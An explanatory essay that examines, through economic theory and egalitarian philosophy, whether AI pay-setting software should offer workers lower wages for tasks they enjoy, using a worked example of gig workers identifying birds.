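# Should AI negotiators pay people less for work they enjoy?

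## How enjoying a job can lower its pay

An AI negotiator is software that sets, recommends or bargains over a person's pay. It may act for an employer, an online platform that gives out paid tasks, or the worker. It can draw on records of how people behave at work, such as which tasks they open first, how quickly they accept an offer, and what they write in messages. From these it can estimate how much someone enjoys a task, and therefore how little they would accept for doing it. People disagree about whether the software should use this estimate to offer less. They may see a lower offer as efficient matching of people to jobs, a fair adjustment for a lighter burden, or exploitation.

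Suppose a platform pays people to identify birds in sound recordings, normally at $19 an hour. One worker, A, opens the bird recordings at the start of every shift, accepts them within seconds, and has told the platform's chat assistant that they are the best part of the week. The platform's software estimates that A would do the job for about $12 an hour and offers $13, which A accepts. Another worker, just as accurate, has never shown any liking for birds and is still offered $19. Nobody has lied to A, and A would still rather identify birds at $13 than do anything else on offer. But A earns $6 an hour less than the normal rate only because A likes the work and revealed it.

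The case is invented, though most of its parts already exist. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that sets pay for gig workers, people who take on single jobs through a platform. The algorithm uses a statistical model to predict which offers workers will accept, then looks for offers attractive enough to get the work done while "avoiding overcompensation". It beat simpler pay rules by up to 10% when the workers differed from one another, and by up to 20% when they preferred some locations to others. The same kind of model could also handle enjoyment of the task, though that is different from preferring a location.

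AI systems also bargain on behalf of individuals. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude trade for 69 of its employees, after interviewing each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one, an employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with her dog. Dog-sitting is ordinarily paid work, but the agent presented the day as a treat. Another agent accepted, and the outing took place without either side paying the other. AI agents may negotiate salaries next. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how AI agents should represent people in negotiations, and lists pay among the subjects.

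Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 21 language models to play a manager assigning a project to either a person or an AI system, given each worker's likely accuracy and how much the person would enjoy the project. Most models gave up some accuracy so that people could do work they liked, although all of them put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose. The study did not include pay, so it doesn't show whether the same models would offer people less for work they enjoy.

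### What a worker will accept

When the software in the bird case arrives at $12, it is estimating A's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which A will take the job. Two things determine it. One is what A could get elsewhere. The other is A's enjoyment value: the money A would give up per hour to do this task instead of a neutral one. In its simplest form:

reservation wage = value of the best alternative − enjoyment value

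If A can earn $20 an hour at a dull but tolerable job and would give up $8 an hour to work on birdsong instead, A's reservation wage is $12. Someone with the same alternative who dislikes birdsong has a negative enjoyment value, so their reservation wage is above $20. A low reservation wage can reflect either enjoyment of the work or poor alternatives. Someone who is indifferent to birdsong and whose best alternative pays $12 will accept the same offers as A.

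How much people value enjoyment at work seems to vary widely. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, found that one third of those in work valued their job for its own sake. One fifth would keep their job even if they could instead receive a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. The choice was between the job and not working at all, so the answers reflect everything people like about having a job and are only a rough guide to how much they enjoy particular tasks. Still, they suggest that a sizeable minority value the non-monetary side of work a good deal. These motives were spread evenly across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so software that offered less to people who enjoy their work would find such people among the low-paid too.

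People also differ in which jobs they like. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for. If everybody liked the same jobs equally, an employer would learn nothing from estimating one person's enjoyment that it could not already learn from prevailing wages.

### From Adam Smith to Sherwin Rosen

Adam Smith argued that pleasant work pays less in *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He listed five circumstances that make up for low pay in some jobs and offset high pay in others: how agreeable the work is, how hard and costly it is to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves, and how likely people are to succeed at it. Smith observed that a journeyman tailor earned less than a journeyman weaver because the tailor's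 work was much easier, while the public hangman's high pay made up for a hateful task.

These examples rest on a general principle, which Williams (2015) quotes as the core of the theory in *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Smith held that within one neighbourhood, "the whole of the advantages and disadvantages" of different jobs must be equal or tending towards equality. Workers bring this about by changing jobs. If tailoring were easier than weaving and paid as well, weavers would take up tailoring, and the extra tailors would push tailors' pay down until switching no longer looked attractive. Economists call the remaining gap in pay a compensating differential. They call any feature of a job that workers value, other than pay, an amenity.

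The principle depends on people being free to move between occupations, and not every pay gap compensates for differences between them. In 1945 Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets published a study of professional incomes that Williams describes as perhaps the first rigorous treatment of the subject. They asked why American physicians earned about 32% more on average than dentists, and considered longer training, less predictable income and differences in prestige. They concluded that free choice of occupation would produce part of the gap, and that most of the rest came from the American Medical Association's limits on entry to medicine.

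Smith's examples also leave out differences in taste, since everyone in them finds the same jobs easy or hateful. The American economist Sherwin Rosen built a model in which tastes differ, first in a general form in 1974 and then in a simpler version in *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987). In his model, the worker sells labour to the employer and at the same time buys the features of the job, so the wage is the price of the labour minus the price of those features.

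The simpler version has two kinds of job, clean and dirty, and equally productive workers who differ in how much they mind dirt. Z is the extra pay a worker needs before a dirty job is as good as a clean one, and Δw is the extra pay that dirty jobs carry in the market. A worker takes a dirty job if Δw is greater than Z, and a clean one if Δw is smaller. Employers differ in B, the output per worker they would lose by cleaning up the workplace. An employer keeps the workplace dirty if B is greater than Δw, since paying the premium is then cheaper than cleaning up.

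The premium settles where the share of workers who want dirty jobs equals the share of employers who offer them. If G(Δw) is the share of workers whose Z lies below the premium, and F(Δw) is the share of employers whose B lies below it, the condition is:

G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw)

Workers who mind dirt least end up in dirty jobs, at the firms where cleaning would cost most. The others end up in clean jobs, at firms that can clean up cheaply. The marginal worker, whose Z exactly equals the premium, could take either kind of job. The premium usually doesn't match any other worker's taste.

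Everyone who is not marginal therefore gets a better deal than they would need to accept their job. If the market premium for a dirty job is $3 an hour, someone who would take one for an extra $1 gets the full $3. Likewise, someone who would need an extra $10 to take a dirty job gives up only $3 to have a clean one. The difference between a worker's pay and their reservation wage is the worker's surplus, which Williams, following Rosen, calls rent. Its size depends on how much tastes vary. If everyone had the same Z, everyone would be marginal and there would be no surplus.

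A compensating differential is therefore a poor guide to how most people in a job feel about it. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, illustrates this with workplace safety. Suppose rising health-care costs lead many employers to make their workplaces safer. Fewer dangerous jobs remain, and the people still in them are those who worry least about danger. The extra pay for dangerous work falls because the marginal worker has changed, even though nobody values safety any less. Compensating differentials are also hard to measure in actual wages, and Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, writes of "persistent credibility challenges".

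### Five workers and one task

Suppose five people, A to E, are equally good at identifying birds. Each can earn $20 an hour at a job they neither like nor dislike. An hour of bird identification is worth $19 to any employer that buys it. The five differ only in how much they like identifying birds.

| Worker | Enjoyment value | Reservation wage | Takes the task at $19? | Surplus at $19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
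| A | $8 | $12 | Yes | $7 |
| B | $6 | $14 | Yes | $5 |
| C | $4 | $16 | Yes | $3 |
| D | $2 | $18 | Yes | $1 |
| E | $0 | $20 | No | – |

Suppose many employers compete for people to do this work. If one of them pays $15, another can offer $16, hire the same workers and still make $3 an hour on each. A third can then offer $17. The bidding stops at $19, because above that an employer would lose money on every hour. At $19, four people take the task, E stays in the $20 job, and the four share a surplus of $16 an hour. The employers' surplus, which is the value of the work minus the pay, is zero.

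In Rosen's terms, the pleasant task costs employers $1 an hour in output compared with the neutral one, and competition lowers workers' pay by exactly that amount. None of the five is quite marginal, but a sixth person who valued the enjoyment at exactly $1 an hour would be, since $19 plus $1 of enjoyment equals the $20 available elsewhere.

The outcome is also a sensible division of labour. An hour of A's time produces work worth $19 and enjoyment worth $8, or $27 in total, compared with $20 in the neutral job. An hour of E's time would produce only $19, so E does better in the neutral job. Employers didn't need to know how much each worker would enjoy the work, because each worker compared a single wage with the alternative and chose.

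A's wage does not depend on A's own enjoyment of the task. If A's enjoyment value rose from $8 to $80, A would still earn $19. But the number of places could change the wage. Suppose employers had work for only two people. Four would want it at $19, so employers could cut pay until only two were left, which happens somewhere between $14 and $16. A and B would keep the work, and C would be the next to take it if pay rose. The job would now pay $4 to $6 less than the neutral job, even though everyone enjoyed the work as much as before.

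### Two kinds of discount

In the competitive version of the example, everyone who identifies birds earns $1 less than they could earn at dull work. This is a market-wide discount, which lowers pay for everyone in a pleasant job regardless of how each person feels about it. The platform in the opening case applied a personal discount, lowering A's pay because it believed that A enjoyed the job. Taken to its limit, a personal discount would reduce each worker's pay to their own reservation wage. Compared with the $20 an hour available elsewhere, A would earn $8 less, B $6 less, C $4 less and D $2 less.

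The market-wide discount costs the four workers $4 an hour in total. The full personal discount costs them $20, and the $16 difference is their entire surplus, which goes to the employers. The same people do the same work in both cases. If Rosen is right to describe a job as a purchase, the market-wide discount is like a cinema charging $1 for every seat, while a personal discount is like a cinema finding out the most each customer would pay and charging that. A would then pay $8 for something worth $8 to A, and would gain nothing from enjoying the job.

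Rosen's theory explains how the market-wide discount arises, but it does not predict the personal discount and, under strong competition, rules it out. If a platform offered A $13, a rival that wanted the same work done could offer $14, and the bidding would raise A's pay back to $19. This would happen even if all the employers knew exactly how A felt. As Mas says of Rosen's model, "nothing changes" in a competitive market if firms can observe their workers' tastes. The low offer in the bird case can last only if the platform has some power over pay as well as information about A.

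An employer may have power to set wages because people like different jobs. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022), in *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials*, studied American tax records from 2001 to 2015 using a model in which workers have personal tastes for particular employers. Someone attached to one employer will not leave over a small pay cut, which gives that employer room to set wages. Heckman (2023) explains in lecture slides that workers still keep a surplus in this model because employers cannot see any individual's tastes, and so cannot adjust pay to each person's reservation wage. They have to choose a wage that suits the marginal worker and pay it to the others as well. By the model's estimates, the surplus is large enough that workers would give up about a tenth of their wages to stay with their current employer.

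Alonzo and Gallipoli (2025), in *The Changing Value of Employment*, give the same explanation for people attached to an occupation. The marginal worker, who gets no surplus, sets the wage for everyone in the same position. The others gain because employers cannot see how attached they are. The explanation seems weaker here. If A loves birdsong and many employers can offer it, competition protects A's surplus whether or not they know about it. But if A loves working for one particular platform, no rival can offer the same thing. A's main protection is then that the platform does not know, and an AI negotiator that can infer enjoyment from behaviour removes that protection.

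The first discount therefore does not by itself justify the second. The market-wide discount is easy to defend. Employers pay what the task is worth to them, which is $1 less than the neutral job, and anyone who finds that a bad trade can do what E does. This defence doesn't depend on knowing anything about a particular worker, and under this discount the people who like the task most gain the most. But it doesn't explain why A should earn $13 for work worth $19. A person can consistently accept that bird identification pays a little less than dull work and still object to A's offer. Defending that offer requires a further argument, either about how personal pay affects the market as a whole or about what people deserve for work they enjoy.

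## The case that personal discounts make markets work better

One defence of A's $13 offer is that setting pay person by person makes the market as a whole work better. An employer with power over pay that gives everyone in a job the same wage hires too few people. If it could pay each person a different wage, it would hire everyone whose work is worth more than the least they would accept. On this view, A's lower pay is part of a system that lets more people do work they like.

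### An employer that sets the wage

Monopsony is an employer's power to set pay because workers cannot easily go elsewhere. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline 2025) sets out a modern view in which an employer has this power whenever it must raise its wage to attract more workers. For much of the twentieth century, economists thought monopsony applied to little besides company towns, but people may also stay where they are because they like the work, live nearby or don't know of a better offer. Mas cites American records in which 40% of moves between employers were to firms that paid less, a sign that people weigh much besides pay.

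In Kline's basic model, an hour of anyone's work is worth p to the employer, and F(w) people would accept a wage of w. The employer's profit is:

profit = F(w) × (p − w)

A higher wage attracts more people but reduces the profit on each of them, including those who would have come for less. The most profitable wage is:

w = p × e / (1 + e)

Here e is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when the wage rises by 1%. The easier it is for workers to leave, the larger e is and the closer pay comes to p. Kline uses 4.5, the average estimate in leading economics journals, which puts pay about 18% below the value of the work.

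Other methods suggest a wider gap. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median elasticity of 1.4 from studies that relate employment directly to wages, which would leave workers with 58% of what they produce. One explanation is that minimum wages, union contracts and fairness norms keep employers from using all the power they have. Online work may be an extreme case. Kline cites an experiment by Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri that varied the pay for narrowly defined online tasks and found that it had very little effect on whether workers accepted them.

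Suppose, then, that one platform is the only buyer of bird identification. The five workers are the same as before, and an hour of their work is still worth $19. If the platform pays everyone the same, it has these choices:

| Wage for everyone | Who accepts | Platform's profit | Workers' surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | A | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| $14 | A, B | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| $16 | A, B, C | $9 | $6 | $15 |
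| $18 | A, B, C, D | $4 | $12 | $16 |
| $20 | All five | –$5 | $20 | $15 |

The platform profits most by paying $14 an hour. Hiring C as well would bring in another $19 of work an hour, but the wage would have to rise to $16 for everyone. C would cost $16, and A and B would each cost $2 more, for a total of $20. Adding D would then cost $18 plus another $2 for each of A, B and C, or $24. So the platform stops at two workers, even though C would do $19 worth of work for $16 and D would do it for $18. The total gain is $4 an hour lower than it could be.

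Kline describes this as an information problem. The employer could make a profitable deal with C or D, but it doesn't know who they are or what they would accept. An AI negotiator that could estimate each person's reservation wage would solve this problem.

### A different wage for each worker

Economists usually study this kind of pay-setting from the seller's side. A seller that charges each customer the most they would pay is practising first-degree price discrimination, a term that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987), a working paper that became a standard handbook chapter in 1989, lists three conditions for price discrimination. The seller must have some market power, be able to tell customers apart, and be able to prevent resale.

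Each condition has a counterpart in wages. The platform needs monopsony power and an estimate of each worker's reservation wage. It also has to prevent subcontracting, which is the counterpart of resale. Otherwise, D could accept a job at $18 and pay A $15 to do it.

If the platform can do all this, it pays A $12, B $14, C $16 and D $18. It makes $7 on A, $5 on B, $3 on C and $1 on D, a profit of $16. It doesn't hire E, who would cost $20 for $19 of work. The workers get no surplus, since each is paid their reservation wage, but the total gain has risen from $12 to $16.

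C and D get work only because the platform is allowed to pay A and B less than C and D. Under a single wage, hiring C costs $20, because A and B must get a raise too. With personal discounts, hiring C costs $16, and the cost of adding D falls from $24 to $18.

Varian proves that the result holds more generally. A perfectly discriminating seller maximises its own gain while leaving the customer no worse off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Likewise, an employer that captures the whole surplus has an incentive to make every worthwhile hire. A post on the economics website Econlib (2016) proposes that an employer with monopsony power could pay each worker the least that worker would accept "plus a penny", and would then hire the efficient number of people. The post calls perfect wage discrimination "quite rare", but suggests that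 paying different wages to a few broad groups would achieve part of the same gain.

Personalized pricing has been rare for good reasons. Varian notes that sellers seldom know what each customer would pay and find it hard to walk away convincingly after a customer refuses. Haggling also takes time. Kline adds that employers can damage morale by paying people in similar jobs different amounts, and that the law limits discrimination. An AI negotiator would weaken some of these obstacles. It could learn from people's behaviour what they will accept, and haggle with thousands of them at little cost. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, expect richer data and AI to bring firms closer to perfect price discrimination, although firms may never fully reach it.

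### Further benefits that supporters can claim

Personal offers might match people to tasks better. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) models a platform that has one job to fill and approaches workers one at a time, choosing the order and the wage it offers each worker. The paper measures success by total welfare, which is the value of the match minus the worker's private cost. Pay cancels out because the worker gains what the platform loses. Even so, the platform shouldn't offer each worker enough to guarantee acceptance. Someone who would find the job a burden will decline a limited offer, which keeps the job open for someone better suited. The best offer depends on how well the worker fits the job and on who is left to ask.

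Customers might gain too. If an extra hour of C's time costs $16 instead of $20, the platform can afford to sell more bird identification, and may have to lower its price to do so. Setting pay individually would also open jobs to people whom a single wage excludes. This could matter most for people with high reservation wages, such as those who have difficulty travelling to work.

Supporters can also answer the complaint that the employer takes all the gains. They can argue that pay should maximize the total gains, which the state should then redistribute through taxes. In the example, the state could take $4 of the platform's $16 profit and give it to the workers. The platform would keep $12, compared with $10 under a single wage, and the workers would get $4 instead of $2. The single wage could not match this because it produces only $12 in total gains.

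### How much of the gain depends on paying A less

Hiring C and D requires unequal pay, but it does not require the platform to pay A less than $14. Suppose the software can identify C and D but can't tell A from B. If the platform offered A and B $12 each, only A would accept and it would earn $7. If it offers them $14, both accept and it earns $10. The platform therefore pays A and B $14 each, C $16 and D $18. The same four people work and the total gain is still $16, but A keeps a $2 surplus and the platform makes $14. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) shows that extra information about customers can lead to many divisions of the gains, so an efficient outcome can still leave customers with a share.

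The gain in the total comes from paying more to people who like the task less. Cutting A's pay from $14 to $12 adds nothing, because A would work either way. The offer in the opening case is even harder to defend on these grounds, because that platform normally paid $19, and all four of these workers would take the task at that rate. Lowering A's pay to $13 wouldn't have brought in anyone new.

However, limits on unequal pay can reduce the total surplus. In *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a monopoly seller under a cap on the gap between its highest and lowest personal prices. For several common patterns of demand, the cap moved some of the surplus from the seller to consumers but reduced the total. The same happens in the bird example if the highest wage can be at most $2 above the lowest. The platform would pay A and B $14 and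 C $16, and would not hire D. A would keep $2, but the total surplus would fall from $16 to $15.

### Other ways to get the same four people into work

The personal wages increase the total only because the starting point is a monopsony. In the competitive version of the example, the same four people take the task and keep the whole $16. A wage floor can help even if there is only one employer:

| Arrangement | Who works | Employers' profit | Workers' surplus | Total gain |
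|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, single wage of $14 | A, B | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| One employer, personal wages | A, B, C, D | $16 | $0 | $16 |
| One employer, wage floor of $18 | A, B, C, D | $4 | $12 | $16 |
| Many employers, wage of $19 | A, B, C, D | $0 | $16 | $16 |

The floor works because the platform has to pay A and B $18 whether or not it hires C and D, so each extra worker costs only $18. *Monopsony power in the labor market*, a handbook chapter, also considers merger control and the regulation of non-competition agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. It reports that wages would typically rise by 15% to 50% if employers lost their monopsony power.

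Supporters of personal pay can reply that these remedies are clumsy. A floor of $16 would bring in only C, and with a floor above $19 no one would be hired for the task. Regulators would need to know the right figure for every kind of work, while an employer with good software could adjust its offer to each worker. Kline also warns that if workers have productive alternatives, a higher wage can draw them away from jobs where they do more good. So the case for personal pay is strongest where competition is weak and a sensible floor is hard to set, which is a narrower claim than that personal discounts make markets work better in general.

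A gap between pay and output also doesn't always mean that people are in the wrong jobs. In Kline's example, all firms pay less than the work is worth by the same proportion. If people take the best-paid offer they can find, they end up at the same firms as they would if pay equalled the value of their work, so there is no inefficiency for personal pay to correct. Using American tax records, Lamadon and colleagues do find misallocation, which arises because employers differ in their power over wages. They estimate that removing the distortions from both monopsony and taxes would raise total welfare by 5% and output by 3%.

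### Who gets the benefits

If the number of jobs is fixed, a personal discount only moves money. Suppose the platform has work for two people. With a single wage it pays A and B $14 each, makes $10, and leaves A a surplus of $2. With personal wages it pays A $12 and B $14 and makes $12. The same people do the same work, and A's $2 goes to the platform.

Information about enjoyment can still improve matching in that situation if the platform uses it to decide who gets the work. Suppose the wage stays at $19 and the platform fills its two places at random from the four willing workers. The average total gain is $8 an hour. If it instead offers the places to A and B because they like the task most, the total gain is $12 an hour at the same wage. The model in *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* doesn't depend on personal estimates of enjoyment. Its workers' reservation wages all come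 from one known distribution, and the platform varies its offers without knowing any individual's reservation wage.

C and D gain no surplus from personal wages, even though they seem to be the people such wages help most. C leaves a $20 job for one that offers $16 and $4 worth of enjoyment, and is as well off as before. Less accurate software might leave them some surplus, since it would sometimes offer more than they needed. But it would also sometimes offer C $15, which C would refuse, and the $3 gain from hiring C would be lost.

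Whether customers gain depends on how much competition the platform faces when it sells the work. In a comment on the Econlib post, the economist Don Boudreaux argues that an employer with power over wages cannot keep its extra profit for long if it sells in a competitive market, because rivals with the same cost advantage would undercut its prices. Customers would then receive much of what A had lost. If the platform faces little competition, it can keep the money. A platform's higher reward is therefore a poor measure of efficiency. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* attributes its algorithm's advantage on ride-hailing data largely to lower pay, so much of that gain is money workers would otherwise have received.

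The arithmetic behind redistribution through taxes is sound, but the workers have lost $2 until the state collects the $4 and pays it out, and nothing in the pay system makes that happen. Compensating A in particular would be harder, because the state would need to know how much A enjoyed the work. A progressive income tax can also distort people's choice of employer, as Lamadon and colleagues point out, because wages are taxable and amenities are not.

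### Would rivals compete the discount away?

The example of a single platform assumes that nobody else can bid for A. If rivals have the same data, the theory of personalised pricing is more favourable. Rhodes and Zhou begin with a well-known 1988 model by Thisse and Vives, in which two sellers stand at opposite ends of a line and customers, spread evenly between them, prefer the nearer one. With personal prices, the less preferred seller cuts its price for each customer to cost. The preferred seller can then charge no more than that cost plus the difference in how much the customer values the two products. No customer pays more than they would if each seller charged everyone the same price, and almost all pay less.

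The same reasoning works for wages. Suppose an hour of bird identification is worth $19 to each of two platforms. Both know that A's enjoyment of the work is worth $8 an hour to A on one platform and $5 on the other, which has a clumsier app. The clumsier platform can offer up to $19, which is worth $24 to A once the $5 of enjoyment is added. The preferred platform must match that $24, so it pays $16 and A's $8 of enjoyment makes up the rest. A gets $3 less than the full $19, which is exactly how much more A values an hour of work on that platform than on its rival.

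It is less certain that workers as a group gain. Rhodes and Zhou show that whether customers gain depends on the share of potential customers who would buy from one of the firms at a single price. If everyone would buy, then under a common assumption about how tastes vary, personal prices reduce firms' profits and benefit customers overall, although those with a strong preference for one product can pay more. If many people would stay out of the market, the result can reverse. In one of their two-firm examples, personal prices raised profits once about 11% of customers stayed out, and made customers worse off overall once about 18% did. With the same pattern of tastes and production cost held fixed, customers lost overall whenever there were fewer than seven firms.

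Rhodes and Zhou note that their model also applies to employers who offer personal wages based on which jobs people prefer. Coverage is then the share of potential workers who would take a job with one of the competing employers at a single wage. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites their results in defence of personal grocery prices, since nearly everyone buys groceries. Most people who could identify birds for a platform do something else, so gig work is probably closer to the low-coverage case. This is a difficulty for the argument, because personal pay can bring new people into work only where coverage is incomplete, but competition protects workers best where coverage is high. Both sides gain in a middle range, but nobody can tell from the theory alone whether a particular platform falls within it.

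In the long run, new employers might enter. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, a new firm that uses personal prices earns exactly what it adds to total surplus, so the efficient number of firms enters. Customers then do better than under a single price, setting aside complications from the number of firms having to be whole. But this relies on newcomers having the same information as established firms, and a new rival would lack the platform's record of A opening the bird recordings first. Rhodes and Zhou find that when coverage is high, customers can do worst when only some firms can personalise prices, because those firms can draw people away from products they would have liked better.

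Giving people control over their data could help. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) describes a market where customers choose which firms can see their preferences. Under some conditions, every customer does better than with a single price. Customers who strongly prefer one firm can reveal this to its rivals while hiding it from that firm. A would struggle to do this, because A's favourite platform learns what A likes by watching A work.

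Even with equal access to data, platforms might not bid strongly against each other if they use similar software. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to make predictions about customers. The more correlated the predictions are, the more often the firms charge the same price, and the worse off customers are. If two platforms bought their pay software from the same supplier, both might offer A $13.

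## The case that equal reward means less pay for pleasant work

A person who cares about equality could support lower pay for A even if it didn't improve efficiency. Suppose another worker, F, also identifies birds for $19 an hour but hates the work, and stays only because the best other job F can find pays $12. If equality concerns everything people get from their work, equal pay leaves F worse off than A, who enjoys the job.

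Compensatory justice is the idea that differences in pay should make up for differences in the burdens of work. In *Compensatory Justice and Social Institutions*, the political theorist Carens (1985) counts the philosopher Joel Feinberg and the playwright George Bernard Shaw among its defenders. Carens complains that philosophers often discuss such ideals without asking which institutions could achieve them, and so overlook some of their drawbacks.

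Carens considers a scheme from Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), in which everyone receives the same income and owes the same amount of work, counted in credits. An hour of unpleasant work earns more than one credit and an hour of pleasant work earns less. If bird identification earned 0.95 credits an hour, someone who owed 38 credits a week would spend 40 hours on it. The planners adjust the credits until every job attracts enough people, rather than trying to judge how pleasant each job is.

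Carens thinks egalitarians would prefer this to unequal incomes, but he still finds it unsatisfactory, partly because it needs central planning and partly because nobody can choose to work more and consume more. It also applies the discount across the whole market, in hours instead of money.

### Cohen's doctor and gardener

The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up enjoyment and pay in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). His example is a woman who could be either a doctor or a gardener. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, calls her Sarah and lists her options from best to worst:

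- working as a doctor for £50,000 a year
- working as a gardener for £20,000 a year
- working as a doctor for £20,000 a year

In the example, £20,000 is the salary everyone would earn if pay were equal. Sarah likes gardening better than medicine, but she would do far more good as a doctor. *Productive Justice* (Berkey, 2026) explains that even on £20,000 she would be better off than most people, because she would enjoy medicine more than most people enjoy their work.

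The case seems to require giving up one of three aims: equality, making people better off whenever this harms nobody, and free choice of occupation. If every job pays £20,000 and Sarah can choose, she gardens and her would-be patients lose out. If medicine pays her £50,000, the patients gain but incomes are unequal. If the state makes her practise medicine for £20,000, she can't choose her occupation. Cohen argues that Sarah is morally obliged to choose medicine freely at £20,000, but that the state should not force her.

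Critics have attacked this answer from opposite directions. Berkey reports that Paula Casal thinks a society-wide commitment to such duties is incompatible with free choice of occupation, while Cécile Fabre thinks Cohen's egalitarianism should lead him to accept coercion when people who are badly off need care. Lang objects that people realise themselves partly through their choice of work, so a duty to take the less attractive job restricts something valuable even if they accept it willingly.

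Cohen objects to Sarah's extra £30,000 because it would not make up for a hard life. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) has no objection to incentives for "particularly unpleasant jobs" and points out that they need not produce inequality, because the extra money can offset a labour burden. A labour burden is any way in which someone's work is worse for them than other people's work is for those people.

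If pay can rise to offset a burden, it can also fall to offset a pleasure. The philosopher Tyssedal argues that Cohen counts job satisfaction as part of what should be equal. Applied strictly, this would put Sarah's salary as a doctor below £20,000, since she would enjoy her work more than most. Cohen's example doesn't go that far, but lowering each person's pay according to how much they enjoy their work would.

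### From equal reward to lower pay

Applied to the bird platform, the argument runs as follows:

1. People's reward from work includes how much they enjoy it as well as what they earn.
2. People who do the same amount of work should get the same total reward, unless they are responsible for the difference.
3. A enjoys identifying birds more than F does, and neither of them is responsible for this.
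4. If both earn the same wage, A gets a larger total reward than F.
5. So A should earn less than F.

The first premise would be hard to reject completely. In *The Solidarity Solution*, Olson (2020) opposes equal incomes because they give too little to people in dangerous and onerous jobs, and that objection makes sense only if the quality of the work counts.

The conclusion leaves open where the money goes. The table returns to workers A to D. Total reward is hourly pay plus enjoyment value.

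| | Pay (total reward) at a single wage | Pay (total reward) with the full personal discount | Pay (total reward) if workers share the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19 ($27) | $12 ($20) | $16 ($24) |
| B | $19 ($25) | $14 ($20) | $18 ($24) |
| C | $19 ($23) | $16 ($20) | $20 ($24) |
| D | $19 ($21) | $18 ($20) | $22 ($24) |
| Employer's profit | $0 | $16 | $0 |

The best egalitarian argument for the full personal discount is that it makes the four workers exactly equal. But the pay in the last column also makes them equal, and each of them is $4 an hour better off. Nothing in the five steps favours the version in which the employer keeps the $16. If the employer's owners are richer than its workers, that version may make society as a whole less equal.

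There is also no reason to compare only people who do the same task. E, who earns $20 in the neutral job, gets less than anyone in the last column. Including E in the sharing would give all five a total reward of $23.20 an hour, with E receiving $3.20 from the other four. A single employer with competitors couldn't keep up even the smaller scheme, because a rival could outbid it for A. Keeping it up would take a tax or a rule that bound every employer.

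Cohen's case has the same limit. If Sarah accepts £20,000, the badly off benefit. That justification doesn't apply to a platform that lowers A's pay and keeps the difference. Cohen also leaves the decision to Sarah, whereas the platform makes it for A.

### The lowest acceptable wage is the wrong measure

An AI negotiator that estimates reservation wages, the least people would accept, doesn't measure what the egalitarian cares about. F could earn $12 an hour elsewhere and would need another $3 to put up with the birds, so F's reservation wage is $15. C's is $16. Software that paid reservation wages would therefore pay F less than C, although C likes the work and F hates it. Equal reward would require paying F more than C.

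The mistake goes the other way for Sarah, who would enjoy being a doctor more than most people enjoy their jobs. The software would still have to offer her £50,000 because gardening is such an attractive alternative.

An unconditional basic income would reduce the first problem. *Compensatory justice and basic income* (2002) argues that such an income would free people from pressure to accept less than compensatory justice requires. If F could live without the job, F's willingness to do it for $15 would be better evidence that the work wasn't much of a burden. Without a basic income, the argument can justify only the part of a discount that reflects enjoyment, even if software could identify that part correctly.

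### What should be equal?

Egalitarians disagree about whether enjoyment should count in this way. Anderson (1999) explains in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that some want to equalise welfare, or people's opportunities for it, while others want to equalise only resources. Many in the second group use an envy test, which a distribution passes if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Olson thinks a version that covers both work and income is better than equal incomes, though she doesn't regard it as the full answer.

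At a single wage of $19, A and E pass this test. A wouldn't swap birdsong for the neutral job at $20, and E wouldn't give up $1 an hour to do a task that E finds no more enjoyable. F fails because F would much rather have E's job. By this test, F is the one with a complaint, and the remedy is to improve F's pay or options. If the platform now cuts A's pay to $13 but keeps a colleague at $19 for the same work, A would rather have the colleague's position, so the personal discount creates envy that didn't exist before.

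People who favour equal welfare can reply that resources matter only because of what people get out of them, and that people don't choose most of their tastes. On that view, A is luckier than E in a way the envy test doesn't detect. The case for a personal discount depends on this view. Someone who favours equal resources can accept lower pay for Adam Smith's tailors and still reject the offer to A.

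Equal welfare, though, penalises people for being easily pleased. Anderson recounts an example that Cohen himself used against another egalitarian, Richard Arneson. Tiny Tim would be happy even without his wheelchair, and the money it costs would console the sullen Scrooge. If only welfare counted, Tim would have to give up the wheelchair. Similarly, a cheerful worker would lose pay to a gloomy one. Anderson objects to letting private satisfaction make up for disadvantages that society imposes. Low pay can be such a disadvantage, and liking birds doesn't reduce A's rent.

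One reply is to measure the burdens of the job and ignore the worker's temperament. Walsh's *Factory Work, Burdens, and Compensation* (1999) discusses the dirty, dangerous and arduous jobs, such as rescue work, that people commonly think deserve special treatment. These features are easier to establish than a worker's feelings. But A and F do the same job, so this reply can't justify paying one of them less for enjoying it.

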